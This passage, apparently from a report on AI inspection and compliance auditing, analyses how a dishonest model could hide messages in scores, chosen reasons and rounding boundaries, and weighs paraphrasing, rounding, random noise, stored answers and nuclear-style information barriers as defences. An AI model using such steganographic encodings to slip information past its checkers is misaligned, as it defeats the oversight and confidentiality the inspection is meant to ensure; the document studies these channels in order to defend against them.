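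The paraphraser doesn't change the verdict, the score or the selected reason codes, so a message encoded in the choice between scores of 70 and 71 still gets through. It also has to keep the justification's reasons. If any one of three failings would justify the score and the model mentions only one, a faithful paraphrase mentions the same one, so the choice of failing can carry 1.58 bits.

Paraphrasing is an effective defence against the encoding that Meier and colleagues demonstrated in 2025, because their receiver needs the model's exact words. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that messages carried by meaning survived ordinary paraphrasing better than those carried by particular words. They also found that a paraphraser that knew the sender's strategy cut the share of messages arriving intact by 58 to 72 percentage points.

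Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to expose hidden content. It rewrote the reasoning of the model that used code words to track coin flips. A receiver that knew the code words and a checker that didn't then each tried to answer the question from the rewritten version. The training rewarded the paraphraser for narrowing the steganographic gap between them. It also penalised any rewrite that turned the receiver's correct answer into a wrong one, so the paraphraser couldn't succeed by deleting everything useful. For comparison, the researchers trained another paraphraser without the reward for narrowing the gap.

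| Version of the working | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Checker's gain in accuracy | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.2 points | 3.5 points | 0.93 |
| Rewritten, no reward for narrowing the gap | 51.2 points | 4.5 points | 0.91 |
| Rewritten, with the reward | 51.1 points | 48.0 points | 0.06 |

The successful paraphraser translated the hidden information into plain words, so the receiver learned as much as before. This helps someone who wants to understand a model's working, but translation alone does not keep a secret. It would help the company only if its checker then read the paraphrased version. A coded reference to the merger would now be in plain words, and the checker could block it.

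The company would struggle to repeat the training without a receiver that knows the code. The experiment also covered only one code and one simple task, so a paraphraser trained this way might not translate a code that wasn't in its training.

Paraphrasers that only follow instructions gave mixed results. Anwar and colleagues tried a mild one and an aggressive one on the loan summaries that hid applicants' nationality in code. The aggressive one was told to disrupt every possible hidden signal. The summaries used six codes, two each in the layout, wording and meaning. Someone who knew only the applicants' finances could get about 70% of the loan decisions right.

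| Where the signal was | Receiver's accuracy on original summaries | After mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The low figures may overstate the protection, because the receiver learned the code only from original summaries. A real receiver could learn from rewritten ones.

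Aggressive rewriting also damaged the content of 16% of summaries, compared with 3% for mild rewriting. It changed 12 years to "a decade and a half" in one summary and presented annual expenses as monthly in another, which made them twelve times too high. A similar mistake in a compliance justification could lead to a false accusation against the company, so the checker has to compare the rewritten text with the records before release.

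The paraphraser should have no access to the records, so that it can pass on only what the original text contains. It should also come from a different supplier from the model that wrote the text, because a paraphraser trained by the same supplier could recognise the hidden message and encode it again in the new wording.

Even a good paraphraser doesn't put a useful upper limit on leakage, because a paragraph can still take an enormous number of forms. A fixed list of reasons is safer for short secrets, since the company can count the entries.

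### Rounding the score

Rounding replaces each score with the nearest value on a coarser scale. If ordinary software converts scores from 0–100 to 0–10, the number of possible scores falls from 101 to 11, and the most information a score can carry falls from 6.66 bits to 3.46. The whole compliance report then has 528 possible outputs instead of 4,848, so it can carry at most 9.04 bits instead of 12.24.

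Rounding loses detail that the regulator could use. Scores from 65 to 74 all become 7, so a company that cuts its risk from 74 to 65 appears not to have improved. The regulator also can't tell which of two companies with a 7 to inspect first. Two companies that score 74 and 75 receive a 7 and an 8, which makes a tiny difference look substantial.

Rounding defeats the code based on odd and even scores, because 70 and 71 both become 7. But a sender that knows about the rounding can choose scores on either side of a rounding boundary instead. If any score from 66 to 76 is fair, the sender can give 74 to send one message and 75 to send another. The regulator sees a 7 or an 8, and the checker has no grounds to object to either.

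A coarser scale doesn't necessarily remove this choice:

| Scale after rounding | Possible scores | Most bits per score | Rounded scores available if 66–76 is fair | Bits available for hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100, no rounding | 101 | 6.66 | 11 | 3.46 |
| Nearest multiple of 5 | 21 | 4.39 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 0–10 | 11 | 3.46 | 2 | 1 |
| Low (0–33), medium (34–66) or high (67–100) | 3 | 1.58 | 2 | 1 |

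In the last row, a score of 66 is medium and a score of 67 is high, so the sender can still reveal whether a merger is planned.

Agreeing on a narrower range of fair scores helps more. On the 0–10 scale, each rounded score except those at the ends covers ten original scores, so a range of 11 original scores always crosses a boundary between rounded scores. A range of five crosses one in only about four cases out of ten, and otherwise the sender has no choice of rounded score.

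Rounding has a similar effect on unintended leaks. If talk of a merger raises the model's score by one point, the rounded score usually stays the same. But in about one case in ten, the extra point moves the score past a rounding boundary, and the regulator sees it rise by a full step.

### Flipping verdicts at random

A yes/no verdict can't be rounded any further, but a small program could reverse some verdicts at random before release. If it reverses each verdict with probability q, the verdict can carry at most 1 − h(q) bits, where h is the binary entropy function, as with the unreliable hint about a merger.

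| Share of verdicts reversed | Most bits per verdict | Wrong verdicts per 100, if the model is always right | Verdicts needed for 99% accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 5 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 10 | 5 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 25 | 19 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 40 | About 135 |

The drop in bits overstates the protection that noise provides. Reversing 10% of verdicts removes almost half the information, but a receiver who reads a hidden yes/no message from one verdict is still right 90% of the time.

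Noise degrades the honest verdict as much as the hidden message. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies break the rule and the program reverses 10% of verdicts. On average, 45 of the guilty companies and 95 of the innocent ones would receive "non-compliant", so about two-thirds of those verdicts would be false.

The regulator could still estimate how common violations are. It would subtract the 10% error rate from the 14% of companies reported as non-compliant and divide by 0.8, which gives the correct figure of 5%. Random flipping therefore suits a survey of an industry much better than an audit of one company.

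Small random changes to a score keep it more accurate but also protect less. If the program adds either 0 or 1 to each score with equal probability, the parity of the score no longer reveals anything. However, a sender that expects this can use only the even scores from 66 to 76. A 66 then comes out as 66 or 67, a 68 as 68 or 69, and so on. The receiver can tell these six pairs apart without error, so the sender can still hide 2.58 bits, down from 3.46 without the noise.

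The model must not choose the random changes, because it could use them to send messages. The company has a motive to reverse only unfavourable verdicts, and the regulator could undo every reversal if it knew the random numbers. The program that makes the changes would therefore have to run where neither side can influence or observe its choices, such as in a trusted execution environment.

### How repeated questions remove the noise

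Noise protects a secret much less if the regulator can ask again. When the program makes a fresh random choice each time, the errors tend to cancel out. At a 10% error rate, the majority of five verdicts is right 99% of the time. Repetition can undo rounding too. If the model's score varies slightly from run to run, the proportion of 7s and 8s among the rounded scores shows how close the typical score is to the boundary between them.

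The remedy is for the program to store its first answer and return it whenever the same question comes up about the same records, as the browser system for choosing adverts also did. The program should still wait until the usual release time, because a faster reply would reveal that the answer was already stored.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) used data from a US health survey to compare adding fresh noise to each answer with reusing a stored answer. An AI agent holds a patient's test results and gives noisy versions to an outside service, which needs them for a medical calculation, such as a liver-disease score, but may also try to work out the true values. The researchers simulated eight such calculations with 200 patients each. The service asked for one value repeatedly, then estimated the true value as the one most likely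 to have produced all the replies.

| Requests for the same value | Service's average error with fresh noise | Service's average error with a stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 22.4% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 22.4% |

Fresh noise protects the value less than a stored answer does, even after one request. The service receives the value again for the final calculation, so fresh noise gives it two different noisy copies to average, while a stored answer gives it nothing new. As the service collects more copies with fresh noise, the error in its estimate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number.

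Storing individual answers isn't enough if the service can ask for related values, such as a patient's weight and then their body mass index, which depends on weight. If the agent calculates the index from the true weight and adds fresh noise, the service gets a second independent clue about the weight. The researchers' system, RootGuard, therefore adds noise to the original values once and calculates everything else from the noisy versions. Calculations on the noisy values can't reveal more about the true ones than the noisy values already do.

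The same approach would limit what a regulator can learn by asking whether the risk score is above 50, then above 60, and so on. If the program answers every question from one stored noisy score, the regulator can eventually find that noisy score, but it can't learn anything more about the original.

Stored noise can also give an honest recipient more accurate results. For the same total privacy loss, a standard measure of how well noisy answers let an observer distinguish similar values, the final medical results were off by 20.3% with fresh noise and 11.4% with stored noise. Putting less noise on the values that mattered most reduced the error to 7.8%. RootGuard can use less noise because repeating an answer adds no privacy loss.

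### New disguises for the same numbers

*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies small businesses that disguise their prices and costs before asking a cloud model for advice. It tests whether using new randomness for every question, so that no two answers share a secret, is safer than reusing the old. Real businesses' costs are confidential, so the researchers tested 60 invented firms with plausible figures. They assumed that the model's provider knew the disguise method and typical figures for each industry, and could link all of a firm's questions through its account. They counted a guess at a profit margin as correct if it was within 5 percentage points.

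One disguise used a secret map to replace each number with another while preserving their order. After one question, the provider could recover 25.0% of margins, not much more than the 20.0% it could recover from industry figures alone. After 16 questions, each with a new map, it recovered 59.4%.

Li and colleagues then compared using new maps with reusing a single map, using an attack that analysed all the numbers disguised by each map together. Over 16 questions, the attack's success rose by 29.4 percentage points more with new maps than with the reused one. Each new map gave the provider another independent view of the same figures, while the reused map mostly repeated what the provider had already seen.

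They found the same problem with a disguise that adds fresh noise to each amount. At the lightest of three noise levels, recovery of margins rose from 18.9% to 51.1% over 16 questions. At the heaviest, it rose by 8.3 percentage points. A test of one answer would have missed most of this leakage, so a company that relies on noise should test a series of answers.

Another method disguised a firm's prices and costs by multiplying them all by the same secret number. Reusing the number didn't protect the margins, because a margin depends only on the ratio between cost and price, which the multiplication doesn't change. Every margin was revealed at the first question.

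### Stored reports when the records change

Stored answers would help the compliance check even without noise. If the company reissues the same report until the next agreed review, a dishonest model can't use each day's report to send another part of a secret. A 256-bit key that would leak in three weeks through daily reports would take more than five years with one new report per quarter. However, the regulator's information could be three months out of date.

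Noise is harder to manage because the records keep changing. If the program made a new random choice after each invoice, the regulator could average the results much as before. Li and colleagues found that most of the gains from repeated questions persisted when the firms' figures drifted by up to 5% between questions.

They point to software that collects usage statistics, which solves this by storing one randomised response for each possible true value. In the compliance check, the program would make one random choice of what to release when the true verdict is "compliant" and one for when it is "non-compliant", then reuse those choices. New invoices that don't change the true verdict would then produce no new random choice.

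This would be a serious problem for an audit. If each verdict had a 10% chance of being reversed, about 81 companies in 100 would always get the right answer and one would always get the wrong one. Nine would get "non-compliant" and another nine would get "compliant", whatever they did. The regulator couldn't discover these errors by asking again, because the stored answers would never change. Infrequent stored reports without random flipping are therefore better for auditing a single company.

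## Does a narrow output make it safe to let a capable model read secrets?

People who propose AI auditors and treaty inspectors often start from a weakness of human ones. A person who has read a company's secrets can't forget them, whereas the parties can wipe a computer after it has given one short answer. The claim that this keeps the secrets safe has five premises:

- The owner of the secrets has counted every output that the inspector can observe.
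- Nothing leaves by any other route.
- The agreement caps the number of answers.
- The secrets worth stealing are too large to fit in the leakage budget.
- The questions don't themselves ask for secrets.

If all five premises are true, the inspector can't get a secret worth stealing, however capable or dishonest the model is. Each premise is true of only some inspections, and the argument fails if any one of them is false.

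### How an AI inspection would run

Such an inspection starts with a written plan, which for the compliance check would list the input records, the exact model and prompt, all the ordinary code, and the permitted outputs. The company and the regulator both sign the plan and load it into a trusted execution environment. The machine's attestation shows each side that it will run only this plan, since changing any line would change the attestation. The company then sends its records, encrypted so that only the isolated machine can read them. The model reads them, a short program reduces its answer to one of the permitted outputs, and the machine releases that output.

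The model will sometimes be wrong, so the plan also needs an appeals procedure. A company wrongly judged "non-compliant" could correct the document that misled the model, or propose a second question whose answer would clear the company. The same machine would then run the check again.

Early versions of much of this exist. An open-source prototype released in 2026 runs signed plans from start to finish on commercial hardware. In one example, an AI company may ask only what share of a user's chat messages concern work, and it receives only the totals. The prototype isn't secure yet. Anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and no hostile party has seriously tried to break it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes another demonstration, by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which each side could inspect the code before it ran on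 private data from more than one organisation.

Breckenridge and colleagues apply the idea to software that a company won't publish. The company submits its source code to a trusted execution environment, where a language model audits it. The environment returns a signed credential containing the result and a hash of the code. The company's live service also runs in a trusted execution environment, which reports the hash of the running code so that customers can check that it matches the audited code. In a trial on a toy web server, the audit found an access key written into the code and a flaw that would let attackers send commands to the database. The researchers left for later work the question of how much proprietary code such an audit could leak.

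The most ambitious design is in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on agreements between rival states. The design would let states show what AI systems their data centres train and run. Each data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. The state would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, run the inspectors' tests and release only the results. The neutral data centre is still a proposal. Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort.

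### Outputs and routes that the count leaves out

If ordinary code releases a yes or a no at a fixed hour each week and turns every failure into a yes or a no, the owner can correctly count two possible outputs, or one bit, a week.

Appeals can make this count too low. The open-source prototype keeps a public log of them, which would expose a company that kept resubmitting altered records until one version passed. After each successful appeal, a language model inside the machine adds a summary of a few words to the log, for example that the company corrected a misspelled name. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry 66 bits, more than a year of weekly yes/no answers. Having the model choose from a fixed list of eight reasons instead would cut this to three bits.

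The premise that nothing leaves by another route is most plausible for a single shielded machine that the company keeps on its own premises and off the network. It is much less plausible for a trusted execution environment that an adversary physically controls. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that no attacker can touch the hardware, and cite a physical attack that extracts the keys used to sign attestations. Their prototype also relies on Google, which runs the machines and signs the attestations. Two companies might accept that arrangement, but the United States and China probably wouldn't.

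Harack thinks today's hardware protection is probably good enough for commercial AI models but not for state secrets, because its designers never meant it to withstand attacks by a great power. Whoever hosts the machine has the best opportunity to open it. Guarding the machine jointly at a neutral site would reduce this danger, but it would require an expensive building that both sides have to watch continuously.

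People can also carry information out. Harack and colleagues allow for human assessors who step in when automated tests give unclear results. An assessor would send one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that observers could see from outside the building. But the assessor will remember what they read, and the one-bit limit doesn't cover what they say later. Harack and colleagues therefore consider barring assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for several years. They also describe a more extreme option, having assessors live in an isolated facility for years, but consider it unworkable in most situations.

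An agreement can easily cap the number of answers. One yes/no answer a week for a year gives at most 52 bits, and the machine can be set to stop after the fifty-second run. To deter cheating, however, Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could subject a state's code to any test that inspectors devise in future, since a cheating state couldn't prepare for it. Such a clause would remove the cap unless the agreement left the content of future tests open but fixed how many the inspectors may run each year, counting repeats and appeals.

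### Nuclear information barriers

Arms inspectors worked on the same problem long before language models. An information barrier is a system that measures a nuclear warhead or its material, keeps the measurements sealed inside, and shows only a pass or fail light. One of the best documented examples came from the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that ran from 1996 to 2002. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains that the project aimed to place plutonium from weapons programmes under permanent monitoring without revealing anything about weapon design. The device would check whether each container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Each check would produce a green light for yes or a red light for no, so one container could yield at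 most three bits.

*Information barriers and authentication* requires that no classified information reach the inspector from such a device, and that the inspector be convinced that the output accurately represents what the device measured. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, because the less an inspector can see, the harder it is to tell a genuine green light from a rigged one.

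In *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), American, Russian and IAEA experts describe how they tried to meet both criteria. To protect the host's secrets, they specified computers with no disks and software on chips that nobody could rewrite. Measurements would exist only in memory that was erased when it lost power. A separate "security watchdog" would cut the power if anyone opened the device during a classified measurement. Data lines would carry signals in one direction only. The designers also removed every software function that the measurement didn't need, which left less code for both sides to check.

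To convince the inspectors, the device had two modes. In open mode, inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium, see the raw data and compare it with the lights. In secure mode, they saw only the lights. The measuring equipment received no signal showing which mode was on, so it couldn't switch to false readings when the inspectors lost sight of the data. Langner and colleagues also discussed a simulator that would feed known electronic pulses into the system, so inspectors wouldn't have to rely on samples supplied by the host.

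In 2000, Russian visitors watched a similar demonstration of an American prototype. The hosts measured two unclassified plutonium samples in open mode and then a real weapon component in secure mode. The Russians chose one of the two samples to be measured again in secure mode, which showed that the lights gave the same answers when the data was hidden.

The parties also had to decide who would supply the equipment. According to Mayhew, if the IAEA supplied it, the United States and Russia would examine it by undisclosed methods, and might reject it without giving a reason or even returning it. If they returned it, the IAEA would have to make sure nobody had tampered with it. The three parties agreed to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together.

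The United Kingdom and Norway later took joint design further. They agreed on a design, and each country built a prototype from it (Hoibraten, 2011). The engineers wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in low-level assembly code, to learn which was easier to authenticate (Norway and the United Kingdom, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, 2015). In a 2010 exercise, the host instead supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection (UK government, 2012). If inspectors can choose one of several identical devices to take apart, a host that has rigged any of them risks exposure.

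The two countries also distinguished trust, which concerns the other side's intentions, from confidence, which concerns one's own ability to detect cheating. They warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust for confidence.

None of these devices became part of a working treaty. Russian and American scientists tested the Trilateral design until 2010 and satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it. In 2015 the British and Norwegian governments still described their device as a research tool. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) lists information barriers among the measures most at risk of making people feel secure while providing little real security.

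An AI inspection could borrow much of the method. The parties could write the code together, test the system openly on invented records, and then run it in secure mode on real ones. They should also plan for faults. The first two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic data, and engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues proposed showing error codes privately to the host, like the private log in the compliance check.

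The barrier's simplicity is harder to copy. Two governments can read a short program line by line, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a language model that way. Testing is also less reliable for a language model. A rigged detector might distinguish the inspectors' samples from weapon plutonium, since the two can differ a lot, and a language model has many more clues that a set of records is invented. The small program that releases the answer is therefore the part of an AI inspection that most resembles a nuclear barrier. It can limit the output to one bit even if the model is dishonest, but it can't ensure that the answer is correct.

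### Questions that ask for the secret

Even an honest and correctly counted answer can do harm if the question is badly chosen. The device in the 2000 demonstration tested whether the component contained more than 500 grams of plutonium. This question was safe because the United States had already made public that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much, so the Russians learned nothing new about the design from a green light.

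Harack and colleagues give an example of an abusive question, in which an inspector tests whether a state's AI model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. The answer is a single bit, but it may tell the inspector how to hide tanks from that state's army. Narrowing the output can't help, because the secret itself fits in one bit. Canonical forms and second runs don't prevent the leak either, because the disclosure is overt.

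The owner can guard against this by reading each question first and refusing abusive ones. That works for the compliance check, where the rule is public and the regulator has little reason to hide its questions. It works less well for tests of AI models, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. Some tests also contain dangerous material, such as knowledge about biological weapons, which the inspector shouldn't hand over. Refusals can also reveal information, because if a state accepts ten tests but rejects one that looks for a particular training technique, the inspector may suspect that the state uses that technique.

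Harack and colleagues suggest several partial solutions. Assessors from neutral states could review secret tests. Researchers could publish programs that check whether a test does what its author declared. The parties could also replace some of a test's secret data with public data, and a sharp change in the test's behaviour would suggest a hidden purpose. These measures would make abuse harder but would not rule it out, because a sophisticated state could design a test to evade the published checks.

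### Showing the model less

The owner can avoid many of these problems by giving the model less to read, since it can't leak what it has never seen and can't infer. The designers of nuclear barriers followed the same principle. In their requirements for an American demonstration system, Whiteson and MacArthur (1999) call for reducing the classified data at each stage to the minimum the system needs to work.

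πCreds can apply this rule before the model runs. Each credential's configuration lists the permitted data sources, and ordinary code can process what they return before it reaches the model. In the experiment on hiding gender in an expertise score, such a step could have removed the line that stated the user's gender, leaving the model to guess it from the purchases.

Removing information can also leave the inspector unable to judge. The clearest evidence is the 2010 exercise, in which Norwegian inspectors visited a British weapons site that stood in for a foreign nuclear facility. For security reasons, the hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the storage containers were made. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the inspectors couldn't identify routes by which someone might divert material, assess whether the seals and the radiation detector would work, or develop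 a strategy against a host that might fake the measurement. The inspectors left without fully understanding what the building was for.

An AI inspector is in a similar position if the company alone decides what is relevant. Suppose the company withholds its merger file from the compliance check, and the file contains a memo about delaying accident reports until the deal closes. The model would correctly return "compliant" for the records it saw. Cryptographic commitments can prove that the company didn't alter those records afterwards, but they don't prove that it supplied everything.

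Random sampling can limit the input without letting the company choose it. If the company has 10,000 documents and a public random number selects 100, the model has only a 1% chance of seeing any particular document, such as the merger plan. If 200 documents show violations, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. If only 10 do, the chance is about 10%. Sampling therefore suits rules that a company would have to break often, but it is unlikely to find a single damning memo.

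The parties could also let a human auditor see more than the model does. The auditor would learn how the company organises its records, decide which ones the check needs, and return occasionally to confirm that relevant activity hadn't moved elsewhere. This gives the regulator better assurance, but it means a person again learns secrets they can't be made to forget. For a company, a confidentiality contract may be enough to manage that risk. A state with military secrets may prefer to start with a small input and release more only if the first result is suspicious. Each further stage would count against the leakage budget.

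### How much leakage is tolerable

The remaining premise, that the secrets worth stealing are too large to fit in the budget, is the most disputed. MIRI is relatively tolerant and would accept leaks of a few thousand bits a second from AI data centres. It reasons partly that a state that has agreed to inspections would gain little from so slow a leak but lose badly if inspectors caught it even once.

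There is some historical evidence that even short secrets matter less than their owners fear. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker concludes that states could probably accept disclosing the locations of their data centres too.

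The opposing argument starts from the premise that some damaging facts contain very little information. The table compares a leak of one bit a week, as in a strict audit, with a leak of 5,000 bits a second, which MIRI would tolerate.

| Secret | Size in bits | At one bit a week | At 5,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a silo holds a missile | 1 | 1 week | Under a thousandth of a second |
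| A site's location to within a square kilometre, in a country of 10 million square kilometres | 24 | 24 weeks | 0.005 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 | 5 years | 0.05 seconds |
| A page of plain text | 24,000 | 460 years | 5 seconds |
| The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters | 560 billion | 11 billion years | 3.5 years |

Harack and colleagues describe a case in which inspectors might want to compare a state's list of data centres with its electricity grid, to find any that the state left out. Both sides would put their information into a sealed computation, but a badly designed series of questions could reveal the location of every major power user, including military sites.

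Baker's examples don't fully answer this concern. The superpowers chose to disclose their bases in exchange for the same information from the other side, but the plan to hide 100 missiles among 1,000 silos depended on keeping secret which silos held missiles. A location's sensitivity depends on whether its owner's defence relies on hiding it, and an outsider can't judge that from the number of bits needed to state it.

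Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are worried about different leaks. MIRI worries that an owner will smuggle AI work out of its own data centre, which usually does more harm the more data gets out. An audited company worries that an inspector will learn its secrets, and a single bit can do most of that damage. Both can be right, so one inspection may need a loose limit on what the owner can send out and a very strict one on what the inspector can learn.

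Even in MIRI's case, the tolerant view depends on how much data the forbidden work has to send out. Stolen weights and shared training runs involve enormous amounts of data, but the result of a secret computation may be a few pages of code or military analysis. With a limit of 5,000 bits a second, an owner could send out about 100 words of plain text every second. The limit would obstruct large-scale distributed training much more than secret use of a model that was already inside.

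A single leakage budget for all the records in an audit is too crude, because short secrets need stricter limits than long ones. The owner should keep short secrets out of the model's input if the inspector doesn't need them, and check whether the remaining short secrets would lose their value before they could leak. If a state let an inspection system see which silos held missiles and release one bit a week, the system could leak the location of one missile in ten weeks. The state would have to move its missiles more often than that or refuse the inspection.
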